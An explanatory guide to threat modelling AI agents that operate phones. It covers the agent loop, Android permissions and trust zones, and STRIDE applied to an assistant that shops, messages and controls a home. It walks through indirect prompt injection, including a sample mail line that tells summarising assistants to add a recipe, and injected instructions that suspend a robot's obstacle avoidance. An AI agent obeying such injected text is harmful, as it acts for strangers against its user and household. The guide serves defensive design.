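# Threat modelling for AI agents on mobile devices

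## What a phone agent is and what a threat model must answer

A phone agent is software in which a language model repeatedly reads the state of a phone, chooses an action and carries it out until a task is complete. People use such agents to book rides, fill shopping baskets and send messages without opening the apps themselves. Google announced Gemini Intelligence on 12 May 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini Intelligence* (2026), it reads the screen, moves between apps and asks the user for approval before checkout. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, released a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on 14 September. Ma (2026) reports in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* that its phone-control function, which uses simulated taps and supported tools, is still in beta.

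A threat model is a reasoned account of what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and what the people responsible will do about it. Writing one for a phone agent requires some knowledge of how the agent works and what the phone's own security covers.

### The loop

In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered nine phone agents and found that they work in a cycle. Their example is a user who asks an agent to message a colleague, John, and remind him to be on time for a three o'clock meeting. The cycle runs roughly as follows.

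1. **Task.** The user speaks or types the request. The agent keeps it for the whole run and splits it into smaller steps: open the messaging app, find John, write the text, send it.
2. **Reading.** The agent captures the current state of the phone, as an image of the screen, as a structured list of the buttons and text fields on it, or as the result of a function it has just called.
3. **Decision.** The agent sends this reading to the model together with the task and the history of earlier actions. The model returns one action in a fixed format, such as "tap element 3".
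4. **Action.** Ordinary program code turns the answer into a command to the phone: a touch at certain coordinates, a string of characters, the back key.
5. **Repeat.** The agent takes a fresh reading, and the model compares it with the goal. The loop ends when the model reports success, when an error stops it, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The third step deserves the most attention because the model receives the user's request, the agent's own notes and the text on the screen as a single input. A stranger may have written some of the on-screen text.

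Phone agents vary in how much the model decides. Wu and colleagues found that agents from phone makers lean towards fixed rules and scripts, with the model mainly working out what the user wants, while research systems tend to let the model choose each step as it goes. A scripted agent copes badly with apps its developers did not foresee, but it makes fewer decisions that a stranger's text could influence.

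Agents also differ in how they get information and act. A screen-reading agent works from an image of the screen, the list of interface elements, or both, and can in principle do anything a user can do by touch. Other agents call tools, which are functions for reading data or taking actions, such as checking the calendar or switching on a boiler. A tool's developer fixes in advance what it does and which values it accepts. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) draws this contrast between older voice assistants such as Siri, which mostly rely on official interfaces, and Doubao, which looks at the screen and simulates taps. Many agents now combine the two approaches. Android 17 adds a framework for agents to automate work inside apps, according to Android's notes for company administrators.

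Tools narrow what an agent can do, but they don't make its input trustworthy. For example, a calendar tool returns invitation text written by whoever sent the invitation. *AOHP* (2026), which proposes moving security checks for agents into the operating system, cites studies in which untrusted outside content hijacked an agent's tool calls or extracted private data through them.

### Who makes the agent, and what it may touch

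A first-party agent comes from the maker of the phone or its operating system and has privileged access. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives Doubao, Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi as examples. A third-party agent comes from another developer and works through interfaces made for other purposes. Some third-party agents, like Zhipu AI's AutoGLM, are ordinary apps. Others, like AppAgent and Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, run on a computer that controls the phone over a cable or Wi-Fi. When the agent runs on a computer, each turn of the loop sends a screenshot to that computer, which usually forwards it to a model service.

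The practical effect of this difference depends on the phone's security. Android's *Application Sandbox* page describes app isolation as the foundation of that security. The system gives each app its own user ID and its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, stops one app from reading another's data.

Permissions let an app reach beyond its sandbox. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), in an edition that describes Android 11, sorts them into five classes of rising severity. The phone grants the first class at installation without asking the user. For the second, which covers things like location, the app must ask the user while it runs. The third, "special access", carries more risk, so an app cannot show a prompt for it and the user has to switch it on in the settings. The fourth is open only to apps that the manufacturer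 installed and approved. The fifth is open only to components signed with the same key as the component that defined the permission, which for system permissions is the platform's own key.

A third-party agent can reach the third class at most, while first-party agents start above it. *ActReal* (2026) describes how first-party agents use permissions tied to the platform's key to capture the screen, launch apps and inject taps directly. An agent without those permissions has to get the same powers from Android features designed for other purposes.

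| Channel | What it makes possible | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Reading the content of other apps' windows, taking screenshots, performing gestures, drawing over the screen | Switch the service on in the settings |
| Overlay window | Drawing on top of whatever another app shows | Grant special access |
| Notification access | Reading the notifications that other apps post | Grant special access |
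| Debugging link (ADB) | Taking screenshots and sending taps and text from a computer | Turn on USB or Wi-Fi debugging |

The accessibility service is the most powerful of these for an ordinary app, but agents have a weak case for using it because the reference page for Android's *AccessibilityService* limits its proper use to helping people with disabilities. Google has begun to enforce that limit for some users. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), Advanced Protection, an optional setting for people who want the strongest safeguards, will on Android 17 remove accessibility access from every app not labelled as an accessibility tool. Turning the setting on will therefore disable most third-party agents that depend on the service.

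### The person the sandbox relied on

Android's designers built the system on a rule that Mayrhofer and colleagues call multi-party consent, under which nothing should happen unless the user, the app's developer and the platform all agree. When a user shares a photo, for example, one app offers the photo, the user consents by tapping a destination in a list, the receiving app accepts, and the platform makes sure that nothing else passes between the apps.

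When an agent makes that tap, the platform still registers a choice, but a model made it. An agent can read an address in the mail app and type it into a shopping app. This moves data between two sandboxes, but the kernel does not block it because neither app reads the other's files. Before agents, the user usually moved such data and noticed when a request looked odd.

Mayrhofer and colleagues list "reading content from other apps' interfaces" and "injecting input events" among the threats that Android must resist. A screen-operating agent has to do both to work. They also explain the purpose of isolating apps from each other: if no app can act with the user's full powers, nobody can trick the user into letting one app reach the data of all the others. An agent that can open and operate most apps comes close to holding those full powers, so an attacker may be able to reach that data by tricking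 the agent instead of the user.

Screen readers for blind people have had the same access for years, but they pass what they find to a person, who decides what to do. An agent passes it to a model, whose output determines the next tap. Zhang and colleagues add that a screenshot contains some things a person never sees, which apps on the same phone can exploit.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads during a task, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent.

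A user asks a phone agent to summarise the day's mail. One message, from a neighbour organising a street party, includes a line asking any assistant that summarises it to finish with a lemonade recipe. The agent gives the user the summary, then a recipe the user didn't ask for. The mail app and the agent's reading of the message both worked as intended. The recipe appeared because the model treated a sentence inside the message as part of its instructions. This case is harmless, but the same mechanism would do damage if the message asked the agent to forward a document.

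*MobileProbe* (2026), a method for testing phone agents against such text, cites earlier demonstrations that used emails, messages, fake in-app dialogs, and notifications. It says the root cause is that agents have no reliable built-in way to tell legitimate interface content from material an attacker has inserted. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* names prompt injection as an emerging threat and describes new safeguards that the company is building into Android for when Gemini acts for the user.

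For a threat model, how an injected instruction reaches the agent matters more than how it is worded. Attackers can easily change the wording. The places where a stranger's text can enter the agent's input are fewer and change slowly, and a designer can list them.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions, which many practitioners now use:

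1. What are we working on? The team describes the system and settles how much of it to cover.
2. What can go wrong? The team lists the threats.
3. What are we going to do about it? Each threat on the list gets a response.
4. Did we do a good job? The team checks both the list and the responses.

Shostack chose the plain wording deliberately. His earlier book, in the passage that appears in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, opened with "What are you building?" He now argues against "building" because it leads a team to analyse the whole system, including old parts that are expensive to change, instead of the part it is working on. He prefers "we" because "you" makes security sound like something outsiders do to a team.

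Teams often answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. On it they mark trust zones, the parts of the system whose components are under the same control and deserve the same degree of trust. The line between two zones is a trust boundary. A data flow that passes over a boundary is a crossing, and teams list threats by crossing. Shostack points out that a team can do without the diagram, and that some draw state machines or message sequences. The diagram is worth drawing for a phone agent because most of what can go wrong starts with text or data arriving from somewhere it shouldn't.

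In answer to the third question, a team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping the feature, pass it to someone else, or accept it. The fourth question, as worded in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, asks whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack sees the appeal of this phrase for beginners but worries that it draws attention away from long-run results, such as whether later tests find fewer or milder faults. For an agent that can open a window, the stricter wording, without "enough", seems better.

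### The running example

The system under study is a third-party phone assistant that runs as an ordinary Android app. A model in the cloud makes its decisions. The assistant reads the user's mail and calendar through tools, receives notifications through notification access, and reads the screen through the accessibility service. It can operate a shopping app and a messaging app by tapping and typing. It controls the lights, boiler and motorised windows of the user's home through other tools. A typical request would be "Order more washing powder, tell Sam when it will arrive, and have the house warm by six."

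Shostack observes that every threat model takes someone's point of view. This one takes the point of view of the team that makes the assistant. The team can change the assistant's code, its tools, what it sends to the cloud and which supplier provides its model, but it can't rewrite Android or the shopping app.

The assistant's assets, the things worth protecting, are these:

- **Private data:** mail, calendar entries, notifications, the contents of the screen, and anything the assistant remembers between tasks. One-time login codes belong here as well, although Google says that Android now hides codes that arrive by text message from most apps for three hours.
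- **Accounts and keys:** the shopping account with its saved payment card, the user's identity in the messaging app, the credentials for the cloud model and those for the home devices.
- **The power to act:** spending money, writing in the user's name and moving things in the house.
- **The record:** a log that shows what the assistant did, on whose request and after reading what.
- **The household:** the people and animals in the house, and the building itself.

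Once the assets are listed, the team needs a systematic way to answer the second question, or it will list only the attacks it has heard about. STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types that goes back to work by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft in 1999. For each crossing in the diagram, the team asks which of the six could happen there.

| Threat type | Meaning | A case in the running example |
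|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | An app copies the messaging app's name and icon, and the assistant opens the copy |
| Tampering | Altering data or code without the right to do so | Someone changes a room's temperature reading before the assistant receives it |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The windows opened at night, and no log shows whether the user or the assistant sent the command |
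| Information disclosure | Private data reaching someone with no right to it | A screenshot taken for a shopping task also carries a private message to the cloud |
| Denial of service | Stopping a system from doing its work | A flood of notifications keeps the assistant busy while the house goes cold |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond one's own | A stranger who can only send mail gets the assistant to place an order |

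Indirect prompt injection fits more than one row. The attacker's text passes for the user's instruction, which is a kind of spoofing, and the result may be a leak or an unwanted purchase. Elevation of privilege is probably the most useful row for it, because there the team has to compare what the sender of a message could do before the assistant read it with what that sender can do afterwards.

STRIDE also has no row for a person getting hurt. Its six types describe what happens to a system, and an open window in January is a consequence that could follow from several of them, or from a plain misreading by the model with no attacker anywhere. The running example therefore needs safety goals of its own:

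1. No window moves while a person or a pet is in its path.
2. Ground-floor windows stay shut while the house is empty or everyone is asleep.
3. During the heating season the boiler keeps the rooms between 15 and 23 °C, whatever command arrives.
4. The lights on the stairs stay on while someone is using the stairs.
5. The wall switches, the thermostat and the manual window controls keep working when the phone, the network or the cloud model fails.

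The temperature range is specific to this household, and a household with a newborn baby or a frail grandparent would set a narrower one. All five goals describe the state of the house, not the assistant, so a breach counts whether it began with an attacker, a software fault or a badly phrased request.

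## Drawing the trust zones and the flows between them

A team sorts a system into trust zones by asking who can change each part and what the other parts may rely on it for. The assistant and the shopping app run on the same phone, but different companies write and update them, so they belong in different zones. If the assistant's team ran its own server, that server would belong in the assistant's zone even if it were in another country.

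Arm TrustZone is a hardware feature of Arm processors, and a phone without it would still have trust zones in the sense used here. TrustZone divides a chip into a normal side, where Android and its apps run, and a secure side, which runs small programs for jobs such as guarding keys. On the diagram, the secure side is part of the secure hardware zone.

### The running example as a diagram

Each number in the drawing marks a crossing. Android also carries the user's touches, but line 1 runs straight to the assistant to keep the drawing readable.

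```
                          user
                           | 1
                     +-----------+
mail, calendar --5---|           |---6--- model cloud -----7--- outside tools
                     | ASSISTANT |
                     |  memory   |
                     |  log      |---8--- home platform ---9--- devices --10-- rooms
                     +-----------+
                           | 2
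other apps -----3------ ANDROID -----4--- secure hardware
```

The local network has no box because it carries several of the crossings already drawn. When the user is at home, crossings 6, 8 and 9 all run over the same Wi-Fi. The example also has no controlling computer, since the assistant is an ordinary app. For an agent that runs on a computer, such as AppAgent, the computer would take the assistant's place in the middle of the drawing, and the phone would move to the edge, connected to the computer by a debugging link.

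| Zone | Who controls it | Trusted for | Not trusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and household | The people themselves | Saying what they want done | Catching every wrong action in time |
| Assistant, with its memory and log | The team | Checking actions before carrying them out, keeping the log | Knowing who wrote the text it reads |
| Android | Google and the phone's maker | Keeping apps apart, enforcing permissions | Vetting the text that apps display |
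| Secure hardware | The chip's and the phone's makers | Using keys without releasing them | Judging whether a request to use a key makes sense |
| Other apps | Each app's maker | Showing that app's own records | Text from third parties, cooperation with the assistant |
| Mail and calendar services | Their operators | Delivering what arrived | The truth or harmlessness of what arrived |
| Model cloud | The model's provider | Answering in the agreed format, keeping to its contract on data | The safety or correctness of the answer |
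| Outside tools | Companies the team may not know | Attempting an answer | The content of that answer |
| Home platform | The platform's operator | Passing commands to the right device, reporting its state | Deciding whether a command is safe |
| Devices and rooms | Device makers and the household | Built-in limits that the team has tested | Readings that someone in the room could falsify |
| Local network | The household and the router's maker | Carrying traffic | Keeping traffic private or unaltered |
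| Controlling computer, if any | Whoever administers it | Running the agent's code | Keeping other programs on it away from the screenshots |

The last column is needed because a zone can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. For example, the mail service reliably delivers every message, including those that carry a stranger's text to the assistant.

### A worked precedent

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) includes a diagram of this kind for a ground robot that takes orders in plain language. A nearby computer, called an edge server, handles the robot's heavier processing. It collects sensor data, writes a prompt, sends it to a language model in the cloud, and turns the model's plan into commands for the robot.

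The diagram has two trust boundaries, one around the edge server and one around the robot. The server runs five processes: the user interface, the prompt builder, the program that communicates with the model, the program that turns sensor data into scene descriptions, and the orchestrator, which converts plans into commands. Three data stores hold the session memory, the robot's skill library, and the prompts with their safety rules. The operator, the cloud model, a fixed camera, external information services, and the physical surroundings are outside both boundaries.

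Nagaraja and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted adviser. They never assume its output is safe, correct or within policy, even when nobody has attacked the model. A team that adopts this stance can't count the model's good behaviour as a control.

They then apply STRIDE to each crossing, looking at the data flow and at the component on either end. Which threats apply depends on the kind of component. An outside party can pose as someone else or deny having taken an action. A data flow is open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A data store is open to those three and to repudiation, and only a process is open to all six kinds of threat. The table gives one threat from each of their six crossings and the nearest match in the running example.

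| Crossing on the robot | A threat at that crossing | Match in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Someone alters status messages to hide unsafe behaviour | User and assistant (1) |
| Edge server and cloud model | The model returns a well-formed plan that orders top speed in a confined space | Assistant and model cloud (6) |
| Fixed camera and edge server | Text held up to the camera ends up as an instruction | Screen contents arriving through Android (2, 3) |
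| Outside services and the server or the model | A false knowledge-base entry tells the model to disable obstacle avoidance | Mail and calendar (5), outside tools (7) |
| Edge server and robot | Someone replays an old command that is no longer safe | Assistant, home platform and devices (8, 9) |
| Robot and surroundings | Misleading patches make blocked ground look clear | Devices and rooms (10) |

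Nagaraja and colleagues drew their threats from three public catalogues, one each for conventional cyberattacks, attacks on machine learning, and risks specific to language models. They found that all three kinds of threat occur at the same boundary crossings. The wireless link to the robot, for instance, can be intercepted, and it can carry doctored sensor data or written instructions picked up by the robot's camera. If a team gave the network, the vision system and the prompts to three separate specialists, each would see only some of the threats to that link.

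Repudiation is a threat at every crossing because no component keeps a log that would reveal tampering, and the provider gives no proof of which answer its model produced. After an accident, nobody could establish whether the operator, the model, a sensor or an intruder was responsible.

### Three chains that end in movement

Listing threats separately for each trust-boundary crossing can miss an attack that passes through several crossings, so Nagaraja and colleagues also trace three attack chains, each from an entry point to an unsafe movement.

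The shortest attack path begins when a malicious operator, or someone who has taken over an operator's account, types a harmful instruction. The user interface checks the instruction's form but can't judge its intent. The prompt builder combines it with the session history, the safety rules and a description of the scene, and the server sends everything to the cloud. If the model follows the instruction over the safety rules, it returns a plan that drives the robot at an obstacle or into a restricted area. The orchestrator checks only that the plan is well formed before sending the commands, so nothing between the operator and the motors independently checks whether the plan is safe.

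An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions it needs. In this chain, the malicious instruction has to reach the model, the model has to produce an unsafe plan, and the later checks have to miss that plan. Because all three conditions must hold, a defender can stop the attack by catching the unsafe plan in the later checks, even without recognising the malicious wording.

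Another attack chain starts with a sign or a manipulated image in view of the fixed camera. The server's vision software describes the scene in text, and the attacker's words enter the prompt as part of that description. The model may then follow those words as instructions and change the robot's whole plan, whereas in an older robot a misleading picture would make the vision system mistake one object for another.

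In the remaining chain, the harmful text never passes through the edge server. While working on an answer, the cloud model calls an outside service from inside the provider's systems. The service, which an attacker has compromised, replies with a false notice that site policy has suspended the obstacle-avoidance rules. The model takes this into account and returns a plan. The edge server receives only the plan and has no record of the call, so it can't inspect what the service sent.

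Each chain can also outlast the session it began in. If the attacker's text gets into the session memory or the stored prompts, the prompt builder will fetch it again in later sessions without further effort from the attacker.

Nagaraja and colleagues did their analysis on paper, without testing a robot, and they name a trial on a physical one as a next step. They tie each chain to published attacks, including RoboPAIR and BadRobot, which both used prompts to make robots take harmful actions. Those demonstrations make the individual links plausible, but they don't establish how often a complete chain would succeed. The missing safety check also reflects the architecture the researchers chose to draw. A robot with a speed limiter in its motor controller would already have part of such a check, so a team applying the method should look for such limits before concluding that its own robot lacks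 one.

### What a phone changes

The edge server is one machine under one administrator. On a phone, the owner chooses the apps, Google and the phone's maker update the system, and each app's maker changes its own app at will. The assistant's team controls only one of those apps. The single trust boundary around the server therefore becomes several inside the phone.

The attacker's starting point also changes. The robot takes tasks only from logged-in operators, whereas the assistant reads mail and notifications from anyone who has the user's address or number, so a stranger can start the shortest chain by sending a message. The screen replaces the camera as an input, and an attacker can reach it remotely too, for example through a product review written in another country.

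Commands also pass through more parties. The robot receives its orders over one wireless link, but an order to open a window goes from the assistant to the home platform and then to the device, and the report that the window has opened returns the same way. Each additional party can delay or alter either message. The user may also be at work when the window moves and have only that report to rely on.

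Running the model on the device helps a phone less than it helps a robot. According to Nagaraja and colleagues, putting the model on board the robot merges the crossing to the cloud with the crossing to the robot and removes the network attacks on the prompts. Putting the model on the phone removes the crossing to the model cloud (6), but the boiler and the windows are still separate machines. Crossings 8, 9 and 10 remain, and the stranger's mail still arrives.

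### How Android and iOS connect agents to apps

The crossing between the assistant and other apps depends on which route the agent takes. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes three routes: AppFunctions, Computer Control and remote tool servers.

**AppFunctions** lets an app's developer declare functions such as "create note". Android keeps an index of these functions, and an agent with the right permission can look them up and call them. According to utzcoz, an independent developer who read Android's source code, before connecting the agent to the app, the system process checks who is calling, whether company policy allows the call, whether the caller has access to that app, and whether the function is switched on. The agent then receives the function's result rather than the whole screen.

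This narrows crossing 3 but doesn't make it safe. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who wants to add the ingredients from Lisa's emailed noodle recipe to a shopping list. The agent calls a search function in the mail app, picks out the ingredients, and passes them to a function in the list app. Lisa's text has now reached the model, and part of it has reached a second app. Calling functions also adds a flow that tapping doesn't have, because the agent reads the descriptions and usage rules that developers write for their functions.

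Android logs these calls and keeps the entries for seven days. The fields utzcoz lists cover the calling agent, the target app, the time and the kind of request, but not the function's name or the values passed to it. From these fields, an investigator could tell that an agent called the shopping app at noon, but not what it ordered.

Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how an assistant can operate apps that have declared nothing. A preinstalled assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission. The apps then run on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots, taps, swipes and types. Only one session can run at a time, and the user can take over.

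Computer Control confines the agent to a separate display, whereas an accessibility service reads the user's actual screen. According to utzcoz, a strict mode blocks every app outside the approved set, and the agent can't reach the system's permission dialogs in any mode. But the agent still receives the whole image of each approved app, including any text that strangers have written there.

A diagram that includes Computer Control needs a date because the feature's access to locked phones may change. In the code that utzcoz read, a session can't start while the phone is locked. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) later reported code suggesting that trusted apps may soon see and control the screen of a locked phone, though Google has not announced such a feature. According to Android Authority's report on the plans for Computer Control, the layer beneath it can also stream an app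 to another device and accept taps from that device. If a product used this ability, its diagram would need another zone for the remote device.

**Remote tool servers.** The app's maker can instead run a server that agents call over the internet through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to models. These calls bypass the app on the phone and Android's checks on calls between apps, and they add a crossing to the app maker's servers. The team can log and inspect a call if the assistant makes it, but if the model's provider makes it, the exchange takes place at crossing 7 and doesn't pass through the phone.

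The choice between taps and function calls also affects how much harm one mistake can do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, points out that a tap carries little meaning by itself but may still confirm a destructive action. A function call is often easier to log, but a single call can do the work of many taps, so an error in it can do more harm.

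Gemini can already use AppFunctions to fetch photos from Samsung's gallery app on the Galaxy S26, according to *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026). Google still calls AppFunctions experimental and limits which apps and agents can use all of it. The assistant in the running example didn't come with the phone, so it can't use Computer Control. To use AppFunctions, it would need to be on the list of approved agents that utzcoz found in the code. It therefore keeps using the accessibility service for the shopping and messaging apps.

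Apple's counterpart is the App Intents framework. Siri AI, the assistant Apple (2026) announced in June, searches the user's messages, mail and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen, and takes actions in apps. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* explains that developers describe their app's content and actions in set formats, and that a further interface links items on the screen to that content. Actions work much as they do in AppFunctions, but apps contribute content to a system-wide search index that Siri draws on. A diagram for an iPhone agent should show that index as a data store, with a flow into it from each contributing app.

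### App makers as parties with their own interests

App makers don't always want an agent in their apps. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone centred on the Doubao assistant. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, users who had Doubao operate Tencent's messaging app WeChat soon said that WeChat had logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. Two banks displayed warnings in their apps, asking users to turn the assistant off. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay among the other apps that reportedly barred or restricted the phone's users.

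The reports agree that the apps stopped working normally with the assistant, but they don't establish that every company singled it out. Tencent denied doing so. WeChat's explanation, reported by Nikkei Asia and cited in *Why ByteDance's AI phone is getting blocked by China's biggest apps* (Singh, 2025), suggests that routine risk controls flagged the assistant automatically. This is plausible because software that taps through an app can look like fraud.

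Ten months later the refusals were explicit. Alongside the consumer version of its assistant, ByteDance published a protocol that gave app makers 30 days to respond. During that time the assistant would operate only apps whose makers had agreed. Afterwards it would gradually start operating apps whose makers had not refused. On 15 October 2026, Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) reported 151 refusals. An updated list had 155, of which 66 were linked to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba, according to 萬's *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*.

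Part of the reason is commercial. Shopping platforms sell prominence in their search results, and an agent that compares products for the user makes that prominence worth less. ByteDance also runs competing advertising and shopping businesses. But 萬 notes that banks and phone networks refused too, which points to concerns about account security and liability. A security executive quoted by Singh asked whether the user, Doubao or the payment company would be responsible if a user claimed that Doubao had sent money to the wrong person. ByteDance suspended the assistant's banking and payment functions in December 2025. In October 2026 it was again restricting the assistant's ability to operate financial apps, as 최 reported in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*.

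Android's older rule required consent from the user, the app's developer and the platform. Computer Control asks for the user's consent and lets the assistant's maker choose which apps to support, but Google's documentation doesn't describe a step where the app's developer can agree or refuse. ByteDance's protocol lets developers agree or refuse, but it counts those who haven't responded by the end of the 30 days as having agreed.

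For the running example, the team should record beside each app whether its maker allows automated operation. If a shopping app locks the user's account because of the assistant's taps, that is a denial of service, even though no attacker is involved. The user could lose control of the heating in the same way if the assistant operated the home through an app's screen, and Xiaomi's smart-home app, Mijia, is on the list of refusals. The assistant avoids this problem by using tools the home platform offers. Approved access is also starting to appear for other apps. Tencent is working with phone makers, including Honor, on links that let a phone's agent call some WeChat functions with authorisation, according to UDN's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*.

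### One crossing under all six threat types

The crossing between the assistant and the model cloud (6) is a good place to start, because every decision the assistant makes depends on it. Its two flows are the request, which carries the task, the screen and the history, and the reply, which carries an action. Several entries below adapt threats that Nagaraja and colleagues list for the same crossing on the robot.

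| Threat type | Outgoing request | Returning reply |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false server poses as the provider and collects the user's screenshots | The false server sends back actions of its own choosing |
| Tampering | Someone on the network adds an instruction to the request | Someone replaces "set the boiler to 20" with "open the windows" |
| Repudiation | The team and the provider disagree about what the assistant sent | Nothing proves which reply led to a harmful action |
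| Information disclosure | The provider stores a private message that happened to be on the screen | The reply puts private data into a message to the wrong person |
| Denial of service | Someone cuts the connection while a task is half done | A crafted web page leads the model to call tool after tool until the budget runs out |
| Elevation of privilege | A line from a stranger's mail enters the request with the same standing as the user's words | The assistant carries out a window command during a task that only called for a summary of the mail |

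Encrypting the connection and checking the server's identity would address most of the spoofing and tampering entries. Neither would prevent elevation of privilege, because the request already contains the stranger's text when it reaches the genuine provider, and the provider's reply comes back unaltered. The team has to keep the elevation of privilege entries separate from the others, or the whole crossing will look safe once the connection is secure.

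### Common errors in the drawing

The diagram should have a separate flow for each author of on-screen content, because treating the screen as one zone leaves out most of the people who can put content on it. A page in the shopping app may contain the shop's own buttons, a seller's description and strangers' reviews, with a banner from the messaging app across the top. The assistant sends all of this to the model as one image.

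Another error is to place the model inside the assistant's own zone because the team chose the supplier and wrote the prompt. The team would then never write the table of threats for crossing 6. A model on the phone also belongs outside the assistant's zone. According to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, Android runs its on-device language models in an isolated sandbox, and this sandbox is a natural boundary for the model's zone. Isolation limits what a faulty model can access directly, but it doesn't make the model's output any safer to act on.

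Teams can easily leave out tool calls made inside the provider's cloud because those calls never appear in the phone's network traffic. Suppose the user asks when the washing powder will arrive, and the model searches the web from the provider's cloud. The assistant receives a date and perhaps a suggested next step, but nothing that identifies the page they came from. The team has to ask the provider which tools are switched on and use the answer to draw crossing 7.

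A team that draws one task from beginning to end leaves out stored memory, because the memory matters mainly in the next task. Suppose the assistant summarises a stranger's message and saves the note "the user likes the windows open at night". A week later, the model receives that note as a fact about the user, without the message it came from. The diagram needs a flow into the memory from every crossing whose text could end up there, and a flow from the memory into each later request to the model.

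## Listing the attackers, and what those outside the phone can send

Every crossing in the diagram carries something that a person or company outside the assistant's zone wrote, measured or passed on. To find who could misuse one, a team lists attackers by position, meaning the access they start with. A fraudster and a spiteful colleague who both know only the user's phone number hold the same position, so the same controls will stop both.

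For each position, the team notes what the attacker can read, what they can put into the agent's input, and what it takes to gain that position. The table does this for the running example and lists the crossings involved by number.

| Position | Can read | Can write into the assistant's input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who can send a message | Nothing, unless the assistant sends something back | Mail and invitations (5), notification text (2, 3) | An address or phone number, and almost nothing for each further victim |
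| Publisher of web or in-app content | Nothing on the phone, though a site's owner sees visits to the site | Product descriptions, reviews, posts and adverts (2, 3), web pages the model looks up (7) | An account, and a wait until an assistant comes across the text |
| App on the phone | Its own data and whatever its permissions open | Its own screens and notifications (2, 3), and more with special access | Writing the app, getting it past any store review and persuading the user to install it |
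| Someone on the same network | Which servers the phone contacts, and any unencrypted traffic | Nothing over well-encrypted links, but false replies or readings over weak ones (6, 8, 9) | Being in range with the Wi-Fi password, or control of the router |
| Malicious tool service | Whatever the model includes in its call | The tool's description and results (7) | Running a service that looks useful, or breaking into an established one |
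| Person holding the locked phone | Whatever the phone shows or reads aloud while locked | Requests in the user's place (1) | A few minutes alone with one phone |
| Provider of the cloud model | Everything the assistant sends, including screens and mail | Every reply (6) | No technical effort for the provider, but legal and commercial damage if anyone finds out |

A stranger who has a user's phone number can choose whom to target and when. An attacker who posts content online can't choose either, but a single product review may reach every assistant that opens the page.

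The provider's row depends heavily on promises, which vary in strength. For Gemini Intelligence, heise online's *Google introduces Gemini Intelligence for Android* reports that Google promises users full control over when the AI acts and makes app automation strictly opt-in. This is a policy that Google could change. Google makes a technical promise for a new scam filter in its Messages app. According to Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*, the filter processes encrypted messages in a secure part of the cloud that even Google can't look into. If that holds, the provider can't read the data but still supplies the model's replies. The running example has only a contract with its provider, so the team should assume that an intruder or a dishonest employee there could read whatever the assistant sends.

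Some researchers also treat the user as an attacker. In *MobileJailBench* (2026), a malicious user tries to get an agent to do something harmful or unlawful, through the wording of the request or text placed somewhere like the clipboard. This threat matters less for a home assistant, because the user can already open the windows by hand, though it matters more when one member of the household uses the assistant against another.

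### The case without an attacker

The list also needs an entry for the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the user has two contacts called Sam, and the agent sends the delivery time to the wrong one. Private data has leaked without an attack. Or suppose the user asks in the afternoon for a warm house by six, and the agent schedules the boiler for six the next morning.

Ordinary failures are common enough for reviewers to notice. Google began testing Gemini's app automation with DoorDash and Uber earlier in 2026. *Android is getting a big AI overhaul in 2026* (2026) describes the launch version as very frustrating to use, though Google says it has since fine-tuned the system. A reviewer's impression is not an error rate, so the team would have to measure how often its own assistant fails.

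An attacker steers the agent towards the most profitable action, while the agent's own errors can lead to any action. But errors need no preparation and can happen in any task, including those that involve no text from strangers. Detecting an attacker's text does nothing to prevent errors, but limiting when windows may open works against both errors and attacks.

### Choosing who is in scope

Published threat models tend to be scoped to fit an experiment. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) assumes an honest user and lets the attacker control only content that arrives through ordinary outside channels. The attacker can't change the user's request or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). *MobileJailBench* instead assumes a dishonest user. Zhang and colleagues put a malicious app on the phone and rule out physical access, tampering with the agent's supply chain and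 direct attacks on the model service.

These limits make an experiment's results easier to interpret, but they are poorly suited to a product, because a team that copied Zhang and colleagues' scope would never consider a thief holding the phone.

A better test is whether the agent lets an attacker do something they couldn't otherwise do. Someone with root access, meaning full control of the operating system, can read the mail and send commands to the home without the assistant's help, so the team can reasonably leave that attacker out. A stranger with an email address can't open a window without the assistant, and therefore belongs on the list even if the attack seems unlikely.

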